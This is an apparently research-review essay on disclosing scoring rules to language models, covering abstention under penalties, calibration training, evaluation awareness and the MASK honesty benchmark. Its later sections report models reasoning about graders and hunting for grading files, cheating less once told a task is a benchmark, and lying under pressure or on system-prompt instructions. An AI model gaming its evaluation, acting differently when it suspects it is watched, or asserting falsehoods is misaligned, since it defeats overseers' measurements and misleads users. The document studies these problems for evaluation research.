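*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in commercial models. It tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on multiple-choice questions with stated points for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. In one extreme case, right answers earned nothing, wrong answers lost a point and refusals scored zero, so answering could never score higher than refusing. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. When offered a gamble with the same points and no question to solve, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

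Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had the necessary skills but failed to combine them. They therefore split the task into three prompts, in which the model answered the question, estimated its confidence and then decided whether to submit the answer. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, this raised the models' average GPQA score from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's from −3.21 to −0.05. Listing the same steps in a single prompt raised the average only to −3.43.

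Splitting the task also helped two early reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 improved from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52. The scores stayed below zero, so applying the threshold wasn't the only problem, and the models probably also overestimated their chances of being right. When the reward for a right answer was eight times the penalty for an error, splitting the task slightly lowered scores. Even a random guess would have gained points on average, but the models refused some questions.

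Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, tried to rule out ignorance as an explanation. They removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, let the model reply "ABSTAIN" and penalized any other choice. They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Even when the prompt allowed that no option might be valid, models still chose wrong options on some of these questions. A model that had worked out the answer should have noticed that it was missing. However, a model may have got the original question right by picking the most plausible option, so the test can't entirely rule out ignorance.

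### Changing the size of the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty over a wider range, from 0.1 to 100 points. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of expert questions. The confidence threshold for answering rises from 9% at the lowest penalty to 99% at the highest, but the models hardly changed how often they abstained.

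The models' stated confidence hardly changed either. In this experiment, warning models of a 100-point penalty for errors didn't lead them to understate their confidence, which is one way disclosure could distort probability reports.

The prompt may explain part of the failure to abstain. It gave the points and named "ABSTAIN" as a reply, but it also included the instruction to "provide your best answer in your own words", which encourages answering, as Moon's extra line encouraged abstaining. Wang and colleagues also tried instructing the model to use the stated confidence when deciding, and to abstain if it was too low. Behaviour changed very little, although the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

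The rule in Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, also awarded points for abstaining. They tested GPT-5 mini on 14,267 questions from PopQA. In the main comparison, a right answer earned 1 point and the other two payoffs varied. The thresholds in this table follow from the points and were not in the prompt:

| Points for an error | Points for abstaining | Threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
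| 0 | not mentioned | 0 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 74% |
| −1 | not mentioned | 0.5 | 85% |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 69% |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 65% |

Mentioning a reward for abstaining cut the share of questions answered by 11 to 16 percentage points, while quadrupling the reward cut it by only another 3 or 4. GPT-5 mini also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.5, because only the 0.2 prompt offered points for abstaining. It seems to have responded mainly to whether the prompt rewarded abstaining, and little to the threshold that the points implied.

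Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention to see what the model would have answered. When abstaining earned 0.4 points, GPT-5 mini withheld 48% of its wrong answers at a penalty of 1 point and 47% at a penalty of 100, although the confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining had risen from 0.70 to 0.994.

Announcing the points still helped. Zong and colleagues' full prompt also asked for stated confidence and listed a few principles about honesty and evidence. When they removed only the points, the share of questions answered rose from 56% to 76%, and the error rate among those answers rose from 36% to 43%. With the points, GPT-5 mini was also more selective about abstaining, withholding wrong answers more often relative to right ones. Telling a model the points can therefore improve its decisions even when it makes little use of the numbers.

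### Why some models did respond

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports better results. The experimenters gave models four-option questions and a threshold from 0% to 100%. They asked the models to choose an answer, privately rate the probability that it was correct, and submit it only if that probability was above the threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its decisions also depended on the confidence it had shown earlier, when it couldn't abstain.

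GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold accurately, though. According to the fitted model, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold was about 1.8 times its confidence minus 98 percentage points. At 80% confidence, it would therefore switch at a threshold of 46%, while a compliant model would switch at 80%. Moon reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A compliant model would have answered all of them, because its top choice among four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

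Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions under the same prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The experimenters then tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's later results therefore show that it can respond to a threshold when the wording is favourable, but not that it usually does.

These findings help to explain why the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment mostly abstained more at each higher threshold, while other models barely changed how often they abstained. GPT-4o and the four frontier models were given the threshold. Wang and colleagues and Zong and colleagues gave their models only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy*, whose prompts also gave only points, describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind".

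Stating the threshold isn't enough for weaker models. Moon's prompts also stated it, in the same note that Kalai and colleagues used, but on 200 questions from a checked version of SimpleQA, none of Moon's four released models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. The most likely explanation is that stronger models respond to an explicit threshold, though not enough, and respond much less when they have to derive it. No experiment has yet varied both the wording and the strength of the model on the same questions.

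The four frontier models date from February 2026 or earlier, and there don't appear to be comparable published results for models released late in the year. The nearest evidence is the test of models' choices described earlier, in which GPT-5.5 chose consistently with medium reasoning. Those choices would satisfy Moon's check for reversals, but they don't show that the model switched at the right threshold. Reasoning alone may not be enough to make small models follow a stated penalty. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of questions at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9, and scored below zero at both.

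### Applying the threshold outside the model

An evaluator who only needs good decisions at a known penalty doesn't have to rely on the model to apply it. Moon tried the following procedure:

1. Ask the question with an instruction never to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, read the model's P(True) for that answer.
3. Use questions with known answers to convert each P(True) reading into the share of such answers that are right.
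4. Give the answer only if the converted probability is above t.

The model never sees the threshold, and a higher threshold can't produce more answers. Moon compared this with putting the rule and the abstention line in the prompt. The gain in the table is the average score above always abstaining, on the scale where a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0:

| Threshold | Answered: prompt | Answered: external | Accuracy: prompt | Accuracy: external | Gain: prompt | Gain: external |
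|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At t = 0.5, the external threshold scored better for all 12 checkpoints, mainly by answering more questions. When both methods gave the same number of answers, Moon found no clear evidence that P(True) chose better questions. Answering exactly the questions the models could get right would have gained 0.237 at t = 0.5, so the external threshold achieved less than half of the possible gain. At 0.75 the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 both methods scored within 0.01 of always abstaining.

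The conversion in step 3 is the weak point. In the comparison above, Moon fitted it on questions from the same datasets as the test questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the model answered 29% of questions with the external threshold at t = 0.75, and scored worse than always abstaining and 0.071 worse than with the prompt. A P(True) reading that corresponds to 80% accuracy on general trivia may correspond to much lower accuracy on questions about obscure people, which would make the converted probability too high. When Moon fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, but the external threshold still beat the prompt by 0.104 at t = 0.5. Skipping the conversion did not solve the problem, because using raw P(True) readings at t = 0.75 also scored worse than always abstaining.

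An evaluator can use stated confidence in the same way. Zong and colleagues compared their full prompt with keeping only the answers in which the model stated the most confidence, and matched the number of answers. The better method depended on the model. For GPT-5 mini, 32% of the answers selected by stated confidence were wrong, compared with 36% under the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the prompt did better, with 52% wrong compared with 57%, and for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the two were almost equal.

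### Training models to follow a threshold

A developer could instead try to train the missing skill. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 trivia questions, with the threshold in the note set to 0.5 or 0.9. The training replies gave an answer only when the model's converted P(True) was above the threshold. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5. It should have answered more at 0.3, which was not used in training, but it answered only 17%. At 0.75, also not used in training, it answered 1%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the rate at 0.75 to about 93%, so the model's caution depended on a particular form of prompt.

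Moon then trained a version on four thresholds, which also meant 50% more examples. This version answered 64% of questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and reversed itself on only 0.1% of questions. It also scored better than always abstaining at two unseen thresholds, 0.4 and 0.6. But it failed a test that Moon had fixed in advance, which required its decisions at an unseen threshold to match the external rule for that threshold better than the rules for neighbouring ones. The request for a short reply also undid its caution.

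The skill may still be teachable despite these failures. The two-threshold training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question, although Moon trained it only once. Training a model to state its confidence more accurately also gave mixed results. After training, two of the three OLMo 3 versions stated 29% confidence for almost every answer, while Qwen2.5-7B learned to vary its confidence usefully.

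*Honesty over Accuracy* reports that models trained separately, each for one fixed penalty, did better than a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt. A developer can use these specialists when the penalty never changes. In an open-rubric test with several penalties, each specialist would behave as though the penalty it was trained on always applied.

### What a score under a stated penalty measures

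Wang and colleagues' results show how far the decision can be separated from the confidence behind it. They took the confidence that each model had stated and applied the correct threshold to it afterwards. The table gives average scores on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 points or more, where the threshold is at least 91%. They divided each score by 1 + L, so always abstaining scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1:

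| Model | Average stated confidence | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

These four models had the best scores of the ten when they decided for themselves whether to answer, but their order reverses when the threshold is applied to their stated confidence afterwards. GPT-5-nano gains the most, because nearly all of its loss came from submitting answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. An evaluator who used the open-rubric score to judge how well GPT-5-nano recognizes uncertainty would have mistaken poor decisions about when to answer for poor confidence estimates.

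The corrected score doesn't measure self-knowledge either. GPT-5-nano scores close to zero largely because it states low confidence, so almost all its answers fall below the threshold and are withheld. When Wang and colleagues progressively discarded each model's least confident answers, the remaining answers averaged 53% accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash and 18% for GPT-5-nano. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate but still scored worse at these penalties because it was overconfident. All ten models scored below zero at these penalties even after the correction, so better decisions about when to answer would not have made up for poor confidence estimates.

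Disclosing the penalty is still the fairest way to run an answer-or-abstain test. But when the models tested so far score poorly, it is often because they fail to apply the rule. Applying the rule is a different skill from knowing what one knows, and it is worth measuring too, since people who have a model act for them will want it to take more care when they say a mistake would be serious. An evaluator who wants to measure the model's uncertainty also needs a probability for each answer.

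## Whether a scoring rule can be kept from a model

Leaving the scoring rule out of a prompt doesn't hide it from a model that can learn it another way. Developers may have trained the model with the same rule or a similar one. The training text may have included descriptions of the benchmark. The model may also detect that the prompt resembles a test and infer how evaluators usually grade such tests.

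### How a scoring rule trains a model

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that higher-scoring replies become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), works as follows:

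1. The model reads a question, reasons in writing and gives an answer.
2. It analyses how sure it is and writes a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. A program checks the answer. The reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.
4. The training algorithm makes replies with higher rewards more likely.

At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the chance of being correct is p and the stated confidence is q, the expected reward is p minus the expected Brier score, which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by stating its actual chance of being right. Because p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. The training program applies the formula, and the model can adapt to it without reading it.

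Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that adding the reward for correctness removes this loophole. Adding the same reward to the logarithmic score wouldn't remove it. An answer with an even chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0.

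*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score but avoids the loophole by separating the answer from the confidence report. The model first writes its answer, which training then treats as fixed. It then writes a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence, and training rewards only this number. The reward is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed and the penalty capped in the usual way.

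ConfTuner, the method Li and colleagues used, calculates the Brier score for each percentage from 0 to 100 without needing the model to write one, then averages the scores, weighting each by the model's probability of writing that percentage. Suppose a model has just given a wrong answer and has a 0.6 chance of writing 90% and a 0.4 chance of writing 50%. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.586, and training reduces this by making lower percentages more likely. Over many questions, the model does best by always writing the percentage closest to its chance of being right.

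### Results on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The table gives the calibration error before and after training. The last two columns are averages over question sets that the training didn't include:

| Method | Model | Trained on | Same set, before | Same set, after | Other sets, before | Other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
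| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| ConfTuner | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| ConfTuner | Ministral-8B | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Calibration improved on unfamiliar subjects in every row, but usually by less than on the training subject. Some failures don't show up in the averages. Rewarding Doubt cut the error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but the error on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after. ConfTuner lowered Llama's error only from 0.147 to 0.139 on StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps of reasoning.

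The usual reward, which is for correct answers alone, shapes stated confidence too. Damani and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA with this reward. It answered 63% of the test questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get these scores. On other subjects it was right 54% of the time, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.46, which again fits constant certainty. Training had not penalized overclaiming, and the model behaved as though the test would not either. An evaluator who leaves the scoring rule out of the prompt would be testing this habit of overclaiming.

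When the experimenters asked this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere. The RLCR model's corresponding errors were 0.09 and 0.26, even when they told it to skip the analysis. The comparison suggests that training can influence stated confidence far more than a prompt does, although asking a model to reflect isn't the same as telling it the scoring rule.

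### A belief or a learned habit

A model trained with a scoring rule might have learned which numbers to write after which kinds of question, without getting better at judging whether its answers are correct. Damani and colleagues' version of HotpotQA gave the model several paragraphs with each question, but they had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A model could get good rewards by lowering its confidence whenever a paragraph seemed to be missing. That habit wouldn't help with trivia questions that come without paragraphs.

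Training also improved the models' discrimination, which would not have happened if they had learned only to state lower numbers. RLCR raised the average AUROC on the six unfamiliar sets from 0.54 to 0.68. Rewarding Doubt raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.66 on the medical questions, and from 0.54 to 0.64 on CommonsenseQA, where calibration hadn't improved. After Li and colleagues trained their models on percentages, the models' ratings of "high", "medium" or "low" confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the untrained models' ratings did. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that such training produces a "general confidence awareness".

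Damani and colleagues found a limit to this awareness. They sampled many answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, but on unfamiliar subjects they were often higher, although less so than after training with the usual reward. A model that is 70% sure of one date in one attempt and 60% sure of another date in the next doesn't have a consistent set of beliefs about the question, and its confidence depends partly on which answer it reached.

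By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for belief, the improvement on new subjects supports treating these percentages as beliefs, but the excessive totals count against it. Neither result shows whether the model uses its stated confidence to decide what to do.

A trained response would meet all four standards if it matched the chance of being right on every subject, gave consistent totals and guided the model's decisions. Calling it a habit would then describe only how the model acquired it. Weather forecasters also learn from their scores, as Brier expected them to. Whether the response is only a habit matters when the training fails to carry over, because the percentages then still reflect the training questions more than the one being asked. Moon's training on stated thresholds failed in a similar way when the form of the prompt changed.

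A trained model also complicates experiments on disclosure. If announcing the Brier score doesn't change a model's reports, the model may have ignored the announcement or may already have been reporting what the score rewards.

### Learning the rule from a running score

An evaluator can also reveal a rule by telling the model its scores. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, adapted a game designed in 2012 to help people judge their own confidence. Their version resembles the REHEARSE quiz described earlier, but with different models and point values. The model answers questions with two options and states a confidence from 50% to 99%. The opening prompt lists the points, sets the goal of getting the highest total, and includes a tip that the key to playing well is to reflect confidence honestly.

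After each question, the model sees its points, its running total and whether it is currently overconfident or underconfident. The experimenters then place a record of the game before each question in the real test. Even without the list of points, this record would reveal part of the rule. In the published example, the model can see that a right answer at 80% confidence earned 68 points and a wrong one at 90% lost 85.

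Fang and colleagues compared two versions of the points:

| Stated confidence | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, both versions | 0 | 26 | 49 | 68 | 85 | 99 |
| Wrong answer, symmetric version | 0 | −26 | −49 | −68 | −85 | −99 |
| Wrong answer, steep version | 0 | −32 | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |

A model that is 70% confident does best under the steep version by reporting 70%, which earns 12 points on average, while reporting 99% loses 100. Under the symmetric version, reporting 70% earns 20 points on average and reporting 99% earns 40, so the tip about honesty is false there. A model that pursued points would therefore behave very differently under the two versions.

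The models did not. The table gives their calibration error on TriviaQA and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, no game | Symmetric | Steep | TriviaQA, no game | Symmetric | Steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
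| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Calibration error fell in all eight cases under both versions. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence across the eight cases fell from about 95% to 86% after the symmetric game, which rewarded a claim of 99%, and to 85% after the steep game, which punished such a claim.

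The models may have been following the tip, or responding to the word "overconfident" in the record. That label was based on little evidence at first. In the example, the model was called underconfident after getting one question right at 80% confidence, and overconfident after getting four out of five right at an average confidence of 86%. Even so, a five-question game produced much of the improvement of a 50-question game. Discrimination rose in six of the eight cases under each version, but fell for both Qwen models on TriviaQA. Fang and colleagues didn't test the points without the record, so we can't tell from their results how much the rule itself contributed.

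### Benchmarks that a model may have read about

Evaluators publish their benchmarks so that others can check and repeat the results. SimpleQA's questions and grading scheme are public, as are many papers that use it. A newer model may have been trained on all of these. To use this information, the model would have to recognize a question about a vice president's years in office as part of SimpleQA, recall how the designers graded it, and assume that the current evaluator grades it the same way.

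A model that recognizes a benchmark can narrow down the possible scoring rules, but it would be risky to assume a particular one. Evaluators have scored SimpleQA both with and without a penalty for errors. Researchers have used HotpotQA's questions both to test accuracy alone and to train models' confidence under the Brier score.

Models do try to work out how a task will be graded. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that reason about "what the grader wants" and search for files with names such as "grader.py". *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the model occasionally considered, without writing this down, how a grader would score its work. But a model can search for a grading file only if it has access to files, which a short factual question doesn't provide. Neither source describes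 a model that recognized a set of questions and adjusted its stated confidence to suit the scoring rule.

A model may be able to infer from the form of a request that its confidence will be scored. Few ordinary users ask for a probability between 0 and 1 after a trivia question, so a model trained on papers about calibration could reasonably expect scoring. If it guesses that the evaluator uses the Brier score, truthful reporting is still best. If it guesses calibration error, it has a reason to make its reports more uniform, which would worsen its Brier score. An evaluator who uses a strictly proper rule but doesn't mention it can therefore still receive reports suited to a different rule.

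### Suspecting a test

Models often consider whether they are being tested. In one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that the agents in one evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how it was scored.

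These were tests of how models behave, and the rates may be quite different for factual questions. A model can also consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts in its behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

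A model that suspects it is being tested is in roughly the same position as one whose prompt mentions a score but no formula. It may become more careful, more cautious or more eager to look capable, and each of these could change its reported uncertainty in a different way. Models also react differently to the same information. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative. Suspicion is a more serious problem for tests of honesty, but it also means that withholding the scoring rule doesn't put every model in the same position.

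A model's conclusions about a test can also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people affected by its actions were simulated.

### Why a guess is different from being told

Even a sensible guess about the rule can lead to worse decisions than knowing it. Suppose a model thinks an unstated error penalty is equally likely to be 0 or 3 points. The average penalty is 1.5, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 1.5/2.5, or 60%. If the actual penalty is 0, it will abstain when it is 50% confident and give up half a point on average. If the penalty is 3, it will answer when it is 70% confident and lose 0.2 points on average. A model that knew the penalty would answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

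Another model might think a penalty of 0 is much more likely, perhaps because most published benchmarks don't penalize errors, and so answer far more often. The evaluator would then be comparing the two models' assumptions about the penalty as well as their knowledge. Different assumptions could explain the earlier results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, but habits from training could explain them equally well.

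An evaluator usually can't find out what a model has assumed about the scoring. Asking would suggest to the model that its response will be scored, and *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a model can act on a suspicion that it is being tested without showing it in its written reasoning. If the evaluator states the rule in the prompt, anyone can read what the model was told.

A model's guesses about the rule also affect what a disclosure experiment can measure. Suppose stating a rule lowers a model's confidence by 10 points when the model hadn't thought of the rule, and has no effect when it had already guessed it. If the model guesses correctly in 40% of runs, the experiment will show an average drop of 6 points. A model that guesses correctly more often will show a smaller drop, even if it would respond just as strongly to a rule it hadn't expected.

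Not telling a model the scoring rule can still discourage misreporting when the rule rewards it, as absolute error does. This works best when the questions are new, the rule is unusual and the developer hasn't trained the model on anything like it. It works least well for a well-known benchmark with a standard measure, where developers also have the most reason to train for a good score.

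## Telling a model that its honesty is being scored

Withholding the scoring rule matters more when the evaluator is testing a model's honesty than its calibration. A calibration test compares the model's stated probabilities with what turns out to be true, while an honesty test checks whether the model says what it believes when it has a reason to say something else.

A model can fail a test of calibration and pass a test of honesty, or the reverse. If it states 90% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time, it is badly calibrated, but it is still honest if it believes the 90% figure. If a car dealer's chatbot believes that a used car has a 60% chance of lasting another year, but tells a buyer 95% because it was told to close the sale, it is dishonest. This is true even if 95% of such cars do last, which would make the figure it gave well calibrated.

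In a trivia quiz, a model usually has little reason to misstate its confidence, so announcing the Brier score adds a reason to be honest where little competes with it. The chatbot does have a competing reason, and the evaluator wants to know whether it will be honest anyway. Offering points for honesty in the prompt biases that test toward honesty.

Suppose the chatbot misleads 40 of every 100 buyers, but only 10 when its prompt says that honesty earns points. Dealers won't include that line, so an evaluator who did would report 10% for a chatbot that misleads 40% of its customers. Stating an error penalty also makes a test less realistic, but a model needs to know the penalty to work out when to answer, whereas it can avoid saying what it believes to be false without being told a scoring rule.

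### How MASK identifies a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built an honesty test from 1,500 scenarios and published 1,000 of them. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends someone to accept as true. Each scenario concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test works as follows:

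1. The model receives a "pressure prompt", a situation in which the truth gets in the way of its task. It might have to write a press statement for a client whom the facts embarrass.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same claim three times. For yes-or-no claims, two indirect questions check that its belief is consistent.
3. Another language model reads the replies and works out what each one asserts about the claim.
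4. A program compares the assertion made under pressure with the neutral answers. If they differ, the model has lied.

If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers show no consistent belief, the program doesn't count the response as a lie. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the program's labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time.

The evaluator treats the model's neutral answer as its belief, so a model that gave the same false answer to every neutral question would count as believing it. One of the six types of scenario avoids this problem by giving the model the relevant facts in the prompt. The evaluator then knows what the model should believe, much as Danz and colleagues knew what their participants should believe when they put the probability on the screen.

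Ren and colleagues also tried to keep the scenarios from looking like tests. They avoided obviously fictional settings and names such as "ABC Company", which might suggest to a model that its reply wouldn't deceive anyone. Announcing an honesty score would reveal that the scenario is a test.

The table gives results for five of the models, as percentages of scenarios. The third column is what remains after subtracting the first two from 100:

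| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no consistent belief | Lied at least once in ten attempts | Belief was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 42.1 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 44.9 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 63.0 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 35.8 | 23.0 |

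Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). But the honesty score is the share of scenarios without a lie, which favours models that know little. Llama 3.2 1B scored 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, although Claude told the truth more than three times as often. When Ren and colleagues left out the scenarios in which a model had no belief, the decline with computing power was weaker.

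This exclusion also limits what MASK can show about uncertainty. A model that gives inconsistent answers because it doesn't know the poverty rate could state a figure with complete confidence in a press release, and MASK wouldn't count that as a lie. To catch overstated confidence, an evaluator would have to compare the probability a model gives when asked neutrally with the one it gives under pressure.

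### Asking for honesty

Ren and colleagues also tested something close to disclosure. They added an instruction to respond "in a way that is honest and truthful" before each scenario's own instructions. This way, they named the quality they were measuring without telling the model that it was being tested. The honesty score rose by 12.2% for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8% for Llama-2-13B.

Without the instruction, the two models lied in 21.5% and 24.7% of scenarios. If the gains are in percentage points, the one-sentence instruction eliminated more than half of the smaller model's lies and about a third of the larger model's. An evaluator who routinely included it would have badly underestimated how often these models lied without it. Some of the gain may have come from evasion, since the score gives credit for evasive replies as well as truthful ones. Both models date from 2023. Current models follow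 instructions more reliably and may respond more strongly.

Another of their results suggests why such a sentence could work. They had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to calculate how much weight each model gave honesty. Models that gave it more weight lied less often under pressure. If a model lies when its other goals outweigh honesty, promising a reward for honesty can make it answer honestly without changing the weight it gives honesty when there is no reward.

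Recent models do much better on MASK, although they aren't told that their honesty is being scored. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three are well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, assuming Anthropic also counts evasions as honest. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) attributes a reduction in lying to training the model to be honest.

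Newer models aren't always more honest, though. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some situations, it was more likely to follow instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to assert claims it knew to be false.

High scores also have more than one explanation. *Smarter models lie less*, a blog post, argues that the share of scenarios without a lie also rises when models become more evasive or less consistent. It adds that a sufficiently capable model could recognize a fictional scenario and pretend to be honest. Models often suspect they are being tested, so a high score on an undisclosed honesty test may already include some of the effect of being told. Scale Labs runs its MASK leaderboard on private questions, so models are less likely to have seen the scenarios, but the scoring method is public.

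### Training a model to confess

After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues sent it a message designed to remove the pressure and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. A model may therefore admit afterwards that a reply was dishonest.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report honestly on their own answers. After the model has answered a user, a system message asks it for a confession, a separate report on that answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a second model scores the report only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated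 on the task.

Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare rewarding a model's honesty separately to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward, and keep whatever it gained from misbehaving. Keeping the two rewards separate removes the kind of outside incentive that can lead a model to misreport even under a proper scoring rule.

The system message asks for an honest and objective assessment, but OpenAI doesn't say that it explains the scoring. The model learns mainly from the rewards what its confession is scored on, as the models trained on the Brier score did.

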